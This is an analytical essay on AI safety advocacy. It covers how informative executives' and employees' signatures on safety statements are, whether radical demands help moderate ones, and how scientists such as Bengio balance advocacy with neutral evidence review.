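Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a signature should change a reader's mind. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 executives are committed to safety, meaning they would accept real sacrifices for it, and the other 700 are not. If 90% of the first group and 80% of the second sign a statement that requires no sacrifice, it gets 270 signatures from committed executives and 560 from the rest. A reader who sees a signature should therefore put the chance that the signer is committed at 270 out of 830, or about 33%, up from 30% before seeing it.

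Now suppose the executives can take a step that requires a sacrifice, and 60% of the committed and 5% of the rest take it. That is 180 committed executives and 35 others, so about 84% of those who take the step (180 out of 215) are committed.

| | Committed who do it | Others who do it | Estimate if an executive does it | Estimate if an executive doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign a free statement | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
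| Take a costly step | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |

The percentages are invented, but they show that a signature's value as evidence depends on how much more likely committed people are to sign than everyone else. If only committed people would sign a statement, a signature would prove commitment even if signing had no consequences for them.

They also show that refusing a very mild statement can be more informative than signing it, since a signature raises the estimate by about 3 percentage points and a refusal lowers it by about 12. So it is worth noticing when a company is missing from a list, as Meta was in 2023, although some people refuse because they don't believe in the danger or dislike the wording.

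Signing more statements adds little evidence about the signer. An executive would have to sign about 21 statements that require no sacrifice to move the estimate as far as one step that does, even if each signature were independent evidence. The signatures would not be independent, because someone who signs one statement for the publicity will probably sign the next for the same reason.

### Why did executives sign and keep building?

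Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the 2023 statement, and their companies went on to build much more powerful models. The simplest explanation is that they didn't mean it. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not think the call was genuine. He said that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

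The executives' own explanation is that no company can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared them to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies in this position would both rather slow down together than race, but each would gain most by racing while the other slowed and lose most by slowing alone. Each is therefore better off racing whatever the other does, so both race. According to a Fudan University summary, Anthropic similarly argues that a company that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its safety goals.

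Amodei (2026) has since given another reason for not pausing in 2023. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His account is consistent with signing the extinction statement and not the pause letter, though it is also convenient for him to believe.

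Insincere executives and trapped ones would both keep building, so the fact that the companies did so doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test is how they respond to rules that would bind their competitors too. An executive who wants to slow down but fears doing it alone should welcome such rules. By this test, Anthropic's cautious support for the amended SB 1047 is evidence of its executives' sincerity, while OpenAI's and Google's opposition is evidence against theirs. This evidence is weak, because a company could want binding rules and still oppose one state's bill.

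A conditional promise would be a stronger test. An executive could promise that his company will slow down by a stated amount if four named competitors do the same. He loses nothing if the others refuse, and everyone can see it if they agree and he backs out. Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day with Amodei's call to slow down. They gave up nothing by saying so, but they now had one less excuse for not making such a promise, because each knew that the others claimed to want a slower pace.

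### Two letters in one week

On 24 July 2026, four days before "Pacing the Frontier", Microsoft led a group of companies in publishing a letter in favor of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and if a company publishes them, anyone can copy and modify the model. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which joined after the launch. The signers argued that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure".

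OpenAI therefore backed both letters as a company. Meta supported the open-weights letter, and its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier". On the day he signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported.

The two letters are logically compatible, since a company could publish the weights of today's models and still want a way to slow down automated research on the next ones. In its endorsement of the pacing petition, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it hoped to develop the tools with other companies and "the open-source community". But the aims would conflict if somebody wanted to publish the weights of a model that could automate AI research, because no government could then control how fast everyone else used it. OpenAI's support for both letters doesn't alone show which aim it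 would give up.

Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. Three days later it published its own position, in which Amodei warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks and biological attacks. This is somewhat better evidence of what Anthropic believes than a signature would have been, because the company passed up an easy chance to agree with the rest of the industry. But Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its position suited its business.

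### Employees with something to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo sent a much more costly signal in April 2024, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and expected to lose his vested equity. Someone who cared little about being free to criticize the company would have signed and kept the money. OpenAI's later promise about equity doesn't weaken the signal, because he made his decision expecting to lose it.

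His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, so it isn't evidence that he was right about the danger. Officials who want to know whether AI is dangerous still have to look at his reasons.

Most employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" took much less risk than the signers from Meta. Of the 1,134 people on a copy of the first day's list from the petition's website, 863 worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, and both companies had endorsed it. A named signature probably revealed more about the 62 signers from Meta, whose chief executive was publicly attacking such warnings.

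Only 70 signers left a public comment, and some of those comments were riskier for the signer than a signature alone. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely.

On that first day, 267 signers, or 24%, were anonymous, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The share was higher for the Right to Warn letter two years earlier. The Hill reported that six of its 13 signers withheld their names. That letter criticized the companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported the later one, so the difference is consistent with people hiding their names when they fear their employer. But 13 people are too few to be sure, and some of the 267 may have worried more about strangers online than about their managers.

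An anonymous signer takes less risk, so the signature reveals less about how much that person would sacrifice, but the signer also gains no admiration. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed "virtue signaling" among the criticisms of the petition, a charge that makes little sense against people whose friends and managers can't see that they signed. Anonymous signatures are therefore fairly good evidence of sincere concern, provided the organizers check that each one comes from a real employee.

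### How costly was Anthropic's delay?

Nicholas Joseph leads Anthropic's pretraining, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. He wrote in his comment on the petition that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down deliberately. Four months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had deliberately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

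Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the pause in pretraining. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public and said it would wait 14 days before using each new one to improve its successors.

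The delay may do little to slow AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cited a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. The 14-day wait would matter more if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, since it would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

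Those figures measure what the world gains, which can be very different from what Anthropic loses. For example, one of Spence's students might spend four expensive years on a degree that benefits nobody else. Here, though, the estimate also suggests a modest loss for Anthropic, because a company hasn't given up much progress if it can put off pretraining for six weeks and reach the same capabilities a few days late.

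Investors did not seem to mind either. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The shares might have risen for other reasons, but they would probably have fallen if investors had expected the delay to be very expensive.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what would have happened otherwise. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone at the company would expose such a trick. If so, Amodei committed himself by announcing the delay, since Anthropic's reputation would suffer if the story proved false.

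The delay is stronger evidence than a signature, but weaker than the more demanding step in the example. Suppose that 60% of committed executives would order such a delay, and that 30% of the rest would too, because it requires fairly little sacrifice and makes the company look responsible. The estimate would then rise from 30% to 46%, not to 84%. Moving 100 engineers may be the more convincing part, since Anthropic can't easily make up for the work they would have done.

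In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was similarly mixed on Anthropic's record, writing that the company sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the 50 to 85.

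The delay weakens one of the industry's excuses, that companies can't slow down alone, since Anthropic waited six weeks on its own. But it doesn't show whether Amodei would stop for a year, and he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

After some earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. A company that announced in advance which test results would make it stop, and let outsiders see those results, would commit itself much more firmly than one that reported a delay after it had begun.

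### Whose interests does a warning serve?

A signature that requires no sacrifice can still be informative if its message goes against the signer's interests. In the earlier example, the official expects a danger of 0.5 before she hears anything. Hearing "manageable" lowers her estimate to 0.35, while hearing "serious" raises it to 0.85. The warning changes her estimate more than twice as much as the reassurance does, because it comes from someone who would rather reassure her.

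This depends on what the executive wants. Suppose he secretly wants rules 0.1 stricter than the danger warrants, because they would burden his smaller competitors. He will now say "serious" whenever the danger is above 0.3, and the official should raise her estimate only to 0.65. Lazar and his coauthors suspected the 2023 executives of a similar motive.

Altman's threat to leave Europe and OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 suggest that OpenAI, at least, usually wanted looser rules than legislators did. That makes his warning more believable. But an executive may gain from a warning if investors take it as proof that his product is powerful. Officials can avoid much of this guesswork by looking at signers like Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google and had no model to sell.

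Readers who share the signers' interests have less reason to be suspicious. Wolitzky notes that when sender and receiver want the same thing, messages can reveal everything the sender knows, even if the sender gives up nothing to send them. An engineer at OpenAI who wants all the companies to slow down together therefore has little reason to doubt a Google engineer who signed the pacing petition, even though the signer gave up nothing by signing.

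## Do radical demands help or hurt moderate ones?

When Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026, he still rejected the halt to AI development that others had been demanding since 2023. Their demands may have helped him by making the delay look moderate. Or they may have made everyone who worried about AI look like a crank, so that it took longer before a chief executive could talk about slowing down.

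### What Joseph Overton meant

Campaigners who defend extreme demands often talk about shifting the Overton window. Joseph Overton, who worked at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s for prospective donors who asked why they should fund an organization that can't pass laws. According to the Mackinac Center, he answered that politicians can pass only what the public is ready for, and that a think tank can change what the public is ready for.

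In the Mackinac Center's example, the possible policies on schooling range from no government involvement to schools run entirely by the federal government. Almost all American politicians support something in between. The center thinks a brave politician occasionally moves the window by endorsing a policy outside it, but that the window usually moves as a society's values slowly change. For example, the United States once banned alcohol, and hardly any politician would propose that now.

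On this account, a think tank moves the window by persuading people that its policy is good. The center complained in *Lehman Talks Overton* that people often use the term incorrectly. In one popular version, campaigners demand something extreme so that a smaller demand will look reasonable. This tactic could work even if the extreme demand persuades nobody, so the claim that it works needs separate evidence.

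### Contrast and contamination

In a 1984 study of who funded the US civil rights movement, the sociologist Herbert Haines looked for evidence of "radical flank effects", his term for the help or harm that radicals do to moderates in the same movement. He later defined how radical a group is, in *Radical Flank Effects*, by how legitimate its objectives, rhetoric and tactics seem to outsiders.

Haines found that outside donors gave more to moderate civil rights groups as Black radicals became more prominent, which counts against the common belief that the radicals had provoked a white backlash against the whole movement. His study, which he developed into a book (reviewed in Morgan 1990, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*), follows seven organizations from 1952 to 1970. Outside income for the moderate groups generally rose from 1957, while two of the most radical groups lost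 income after 1965. Haines also pointed out that Congress passed the main civil rights laws, which met long-standing moderate demands, during a racial crisis.

Morgan's main complaint was that 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing. Even complete figures would not rule out another explanation, that donors gave more because the cause itself was becoming popular.

Radicals can help moderates through contrast or hurt them through contamination. Contrast occurs when someone who has just heard a call to shut down every large data center finds mandatory safety tests rather mild. Contamination occurs when the same person decides that people who worry about AI are extremists and distrusts the safety tests too. Both can happen in the same audience, so a study measures only which effect is stronger.

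### Radical tactics and radical demands

The radicals Haines studied often differed from the moderates in both their demands and their tactics. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) separated demands from tactics in two online experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*.

In the second, 1,656 Americans read about a climate group. A random half read that the group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the rest read that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Independently, half read that its members held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and half read that they damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of another, moderate group and rated their support for it from 0 to 100.

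| First group's demand | Support for the moderate group after peaceful tactics | After radical tactics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase out fossil fuels over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End all use within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2, or about 0.14 standard deviations. People also saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more, which fits the contrast explanation. The radical demand did not significantly change any rating of the moderate group.

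The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants and gave similar results. Radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, again about 0.14 standard deviations. A demand to end all use of animals for food made people identify somewhat more with the moderates but did not significantly increase support for them.

In the animal rights experiment, the extreme demand cut support for the group that made it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop caused by radical tactics (3.94 to 2.99). The extreme demand had no measurable effect on support for the moderates.

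Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts a group's actions more than its stated aims, which the group can word to suit its image. They also warn that their design made people more likely to contrast the two groups, because participants read about both within minutes. A voter who hears about them months apart might think of them as one group. The experiments also included no opponents trying to convince people that the moderate group was the same as the radical one.

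In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) studied a real campaign in which the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, a protest research group, had the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

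The effect was small. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which accounts for about 0.02 points of support, a third of the total rise. The UN climate summit, held at the same time, may explain much of the rest. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more supportive of climate policies, and there were signs that those who initially disliked the moderates became less supportive of these policies.

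Other studies disagree about whether radical tactics help moderates. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran one experiment with 485 people on a British campus campaign and another with 455 on American opposition to fracking. The radicals increased support for the moderates in the campus experiment, but in the fracking experiment they only reduced support for themselves. The largest experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, had 8,001 French participants and found no benefit to a moderate group. Reading about extreme protests also made people less supportive of climate policies such as a carbon tax. By contrast, a study covered in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) found that extreme tactics reduced support for the activists but not for their cause.

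Most radicals in AI safety are radical only in their demands, so this dispute matters less for AI than it may seem. A magazine article or peaceful march demanding a complete halt most closely resembles the cases in which Simpson's experiments found almost no flank effect.

### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known radical demand in TIME on 29 March 2023. He called the six-month pause "an improvement on the margin" and wrote that he respected everyone who had signed the letter, but he didn't sign because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under anything like current conditions. He thought that learning to build one safely could easily take 30 years, and that humanity would not get a second try.

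He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large computer clusters, track every specialized chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

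Readers argued about that sentence more than any other. Two days later Yudkowsky added that he had not suggested a nuclear first strike. He said governments should state in advance what would make them use force, because confusion about this had helped start both world wars. He also thought it dishonest to call for a treaty while hiding that force would have to back it. He did not expect any government to adopt his plan.

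Yudkowsky asked for a worldwide shutdown because he thought one was necessary, not to make a six-month pause look modest. He also thought that people new to the subject deserved to hear that it was necessary. His approach is closer to what Overton had in mind than to the popular version of Overton's idea.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter expected the article to fail and to make AI safety researchers less credible to people who had been sympathetic. Another argued that extreme talk might draw attention to the cause and increase support for its moderates. A third sent the article to four friends outside AI. One friend thought it made sense to slow AI drastically because experts took the danger seriously. Another wanted safeguards but found the article "overwrought". A reporter raised the article at a White House briefing.

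Two months later, the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement. The call for airstrikes may have made a call to prioritize reducing extinction risk look moderate, but the timing is weak evidence of this because GPT-4 was also new that spring and Hinton had just left Google.

### Does asking for a pause use up political capital?

Advocates sometimes talk about political capital, meaning goodwill that they use up by asking for things. A lobbyist who asks a senator for a worldwide halt may find it harder to get a second meeting about incident reports. Simpson's experiments provide some evidence for this worry, because the group that made the extreme demand lost a lot of support. They provide less evidence that one group's demand makes it harder for a different group to get a meeting.

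Some organizations can make radical demands while others make moderate ones. PauseAI, a protest group, calls for a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm has worked on much milder bills. But this division is incomplete, because Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have supported both a prohibition on superintelligence and modest regulation. A critic of the modest regulation can easily quote them on the prohibition.

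Nate Soares thinks advocates worry too much about political capital. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argued that people can tell when someone is ashamed of a belief and treat it accordingly. He described a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The most serious risk any of them raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a bigger worry.

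Soares applied the same argument to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. He had advised its drafters, unsuccessfully, to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose stronger rules. He thinks politicians saw the final bill as an attempt by big companies to keep out competitors, because people who expected everyone to die would demand more than annual reports. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded instead that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have passed.

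Soares admits that the veto fits both views. Later events support his friend's view, because Newsom signed the weaker SB 53 a year later. But Soares could answer that SB 53 isn't the kind of success he wanted, because requiring companies to publish safety frameworks does little to prevent extinction.

Soares's main new evidence was the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had done so publicly when he wrote the essay. Soares took the private praise as a sign that the public conversation was ready to start. It equally shows that these politicians still thought the subject was risky for them, and the Overton window describes this kind of political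 risk. His friend was impressed by the endorsements, but noted that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

A campaign can be blunt about the danger without making a radical demand. ControlAI asked British politicians to support a text that cited the risk of extinction but demanded only binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 members of Parliament and the House of Lords had backed it by December 2025. Soares's argument about shame supports this approach as much as it supports a call for a shutdown, but his argument that a mild request makes the warning look insincere favors the call for a shutdown.

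### Tests of messages about AI

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, reports how an audience reacted to Soares's own message. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. The paper groups its 89 respondents by how much they already knew about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. So a blunt warning didn't drive newcomers away, though these newcomers had chosen to attend a talk about a book with a similarly blunt title.

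People can accept a warning without doing anything about it. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. It also cites PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London that February.

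Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the order of the argument matters. The company showed messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans that July and August. Both groups responded well to a case for safety rules that began with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face attack, and only then to catastrophe. An advocate could use that order and still be completely blunt about catastrophe at the end.

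None of these studies tested the radical flank effect. To test it, researchers would have to show some people a call to halt AI and others a milder call, then ask everyone about the same moderate proposal. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) argues that activists inside technology companies would benefit from a radical flank. Its new evidence is mainly the opinions of a few current and former employees about which actions are risky or effective, and a count of past protests at Google and Microsoft. This evidence can't show whether a radical flank would help.

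The climate research becomes more relevant if anyone in AI safety does use radical tactics. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. This was right, and it was also sensible because Simpson and colleagues expect radical groups to be more likely to hurt moderate ones when the public can't tell them apart.

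### What prominent people would endorse

This table shows how far some prominent people and companies were willing to go between 2023 and 2026.

| Date | What they endorsed | Where they stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called extinction risk a priority | None had signed the call for a six-month pause |
| August 2024 | Anthropic cautiously favored SB 1047 | OpenAI and Google opposed it |
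| October 2025 | Mike Mullen, Susan Rice and Steve Bannon called for a prohibition on superintelligence | No head of a leading American AI company signed |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported building tools to slow AI | The petition asked nobody to slow down yet |
| September 2026 | The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's call to slow down | They made no binding promise |
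| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks | Amodei still opposed stopping AI development |

AI executives' positions shifted a long way in three years, but not all governments followed. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI and rejected international control of the technology. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that the EU delayed and slimmed down key parts of its AI Act. A position can therefore become acceptable to AI executives while becoming harder to defend to US or EU policymakers.

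### Advocacy, progress or incidents?

The explanation closest to Overton's own is that public opinion changed, but much of the public agreed early. In July 2023, YouGov showed 1,001 American voters the exact words of the extinction statement, and 70% agreed. Politicians could have repeated the statement then without offending most voters, but they may have seen little reason to, since voters can agree with a statement about AI and still vote on other issues.

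The public has since become warier of AI, though fear of extinction isn't the main reason. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42% of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June 2026 said they deliberately limited their use of AI, mostly because of concerns about privacy and security.

Progress in AI explains the executives' change of position better. Amodei said he supported a slowdown in 2026 but not in 2023 because the earlier models were too weak for the extra time to be useful. The July petition was about AI automating AI research, a distant prospect in 2023. But progress also makes AI more profitable and gives countries more reason to race. Between 2023 and 2025, the models improved greatly while the US government became less willing to regulate them.

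Incidents can't explain the early changes, because the extinction statement and the call for a prohibition both came before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had also suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June 2026, a month before the attack. The attack probably persuaded more employees to sign the July petition, and it and similar break-ins clearly contributed a lot to that autumn's demands. Without these incidents, 400 researchers probably would not have signed the October containment letter.

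The best evidence that advocacy works is that the 22 leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September 2026 used phrases that almost certainly came from the employees' petition. But advocacy has failed in other cases, such as the long campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners seem to have the most influence when events have already made officials look for something to say and a text is ready for them to use.

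That evidence concerns a moderate petition, so it doesn't show that anyone benefited from the people demanding a halt. The petition's supporters did use those people for contrast, explaining "pacing" partly by assuring people that it was not a pause. That contrast depended on others asking for a pause. But the supporters also had to avoid being associated with the word, which suggests that three years of campaigning had not made a call for a "pause" safe for most AI company employees to sign.

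## Should scientists make policy demands at all?

Officials ask scientists for advice partly because they expect impartiality. A scientist who demands a pause in AI development, or even signs a short statement about priorities, may lose some of the trust that made their signature valuable.

### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for experts in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, which he summarizes in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. The AI examples in this table are not his.

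| Role | What the expert does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure scientist | Does research and stays out of policy | Publishes a paper on why models deceive people |
| Science arbiter | Answers officials' factual questions | Tells a minister whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks |
| Issue advocate | Tries to narrow the choice, often to one option | Signs a call for a six-month pause |
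| Honest broker | Clarifies or widens the choice | Lists several ways to slow AI development and what each would cost |

Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist, since funders expect useful results. He compares an honest broker to a travel website, which shows people possible destinations without telling them which to choose. He thinks committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals do, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. He considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy.

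He does object to "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as if it were a scientific result. Suppose a researcher who wants a ban on superintelligence tells a parliamentary committee that "the science requires" one. A member who opposes the ban now has to attack the science. Pielke has accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, of stealth advocacy, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*

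The right role for scientists also depends on the problem. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with abortion policy. Everyone in the tornado's path wants to live, so an expert who tells them where it is has nearly settled what they should do. A biologist can't settle abortion policy this way, because people disagree about values. Extinction from AI is like the tornado in that almost nobody wants it, but people disagree about whether it is coming, and guarding against it could mean giving up years of benefits from AI.

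### Where the AI statements fit

"AI could cause human extinction" is a factual claim, though a disputed one. A scientist who says it in answer to an official's question is acting as an arbiter. The 2023 statement that reducing this risk "should be a global priority" goes beyond a factual claim, because facts alone can't establish what anyone should do.

Suppose two people agree that spending $10 billion on AI safety would cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives on average, but there is a 99.9% chance that the money would make no difference. They also agree that the same money would certainly save two million people from disease. One would spend the money on AI safety and the other on fighting disease. They agree on all the facts, so no experiment could show who is right.

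Pielke counts support for "directions of travel" as advocacy, so signing the 2023 statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, was a mild form of issue advocacy. Leaving out policies made the statement easier to sign but didn't make it neutral. It may also have made the value judgment harder to notice, since a reader who sees hundreds of experts agree on one sentence could mistake that sentence for a scientific finding.

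Procedural demands are advocacy even when they would give governments more options, as Pielke's honest broker can also do. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted tools that would create a new option for governments, but they also asked the US government to support those tools. An honest broker would let the government decide whether the tools were worth building.

The scientists' detailed proposals, such as spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, are open advocacy. To act as honest brokers, the scientists would also have to include options they reject, such as leaving companies alone, and describe the advantages of each option.

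The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence separates facts from values better than most of these texts, by having scientists judge whether superintelligence is safe and the public judge whether it is wanted. But the separation is incomplete, because scientists might estimate that a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but whether that is safe enough is a value judgment.

### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

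Bengio signed the 2023 pause letter, the extinction statement, the call to prohibit superintelligence and the October 2026 containment letter. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments set up after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The report's original mandate ruled out policy recommendations, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

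The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) was written to "synthesise scientific evidence to support informed policymaking" and makes no specific policy recommendations. Its more than 30 writers had full discretion over the content. Reviewers included experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations, as well as companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bengio, the chair, has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, but according to a disclaimer it doesn't necessarily represent his views.

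Some contributors have publicly disagreed with Bengio. Sayash Kapoor, a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, called the pause letter misleading in 2023. Their involvement makes it harder for Bengio to slip his own preferences into the text.

Bengio also co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa, under the same restriction. When they presented its first report in July 2026, a reporter asked whether the restriction was a mistake. The reporter said that the IPCC had also confined itself to explaining the science, that "it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since joined the fight against climate change as a result.

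Bengio replied that he and Ressa are active in policy discussions outside the panel, according to a United Nations transcript. Within the panel, he said, they separate "truth" from "preferences" because "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. He had said earlier that recommendations would politicize the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence.

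Yoshua Bengio sometimes makes clear which role he is speaking in. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the second International AI Safety Report, he said that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest", and made clear that he was speaking as a researcher, not as the report's chair.

This is close to what Pielke recommends, since Bengio advocates openly as an individual and leaves the evidence to a committee. But advocating and assessing evidence are hard to keep separate. At the UN briefing, Ressa said that the "most urgent governance shift" was from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it, which sounds like a recommendation.

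Choosing what to study also involves values. The second International AI Safety Report focuses on "emerging risks" from the most advanced AI and leaves out subjects the first one covered, including bias, privacy and copyright. The writers explained that they chose this scope to complement other assessments, such as the UN panel's. Someone who thinks Bengio exaggerates future dangers could still suspect that his preferences influenced the choice.

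A neutral panel may also have to understate its members' concern. Ressa called the UN report "the minimum we all agree on", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Underdal's law of the least ambitious program seems to apply to descriptions of a danger as well as to demands. Officials who read only the panel's report would not learn how worried some members are, which is one reason for those members to speak separately.

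Bengio's advocacy has become stronger. In an October essay for Transformer, Bengio (2026) asked researchers who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies. He wrote that LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, and others like it lacked "time, and people like you". Readers of that essay may find it harder to believe that the next International AI Safety Report is neutral.

### Does advocacy cost scientists trust?

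In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested how people react when a climate scientist takes a position. As one of them explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, participants read a biography of a fictional scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from a recent research finding to support for a particular policy.

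The 1,235 participants found Wilson about as credible when he discussed policy options or urged people to act as when he only reported science. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, his credibility fell only when he called for new nuclear power plants. It did not fall when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, which is also a specific policy. So participants seem to have objected to nuclear power rather than to specific demands in general.

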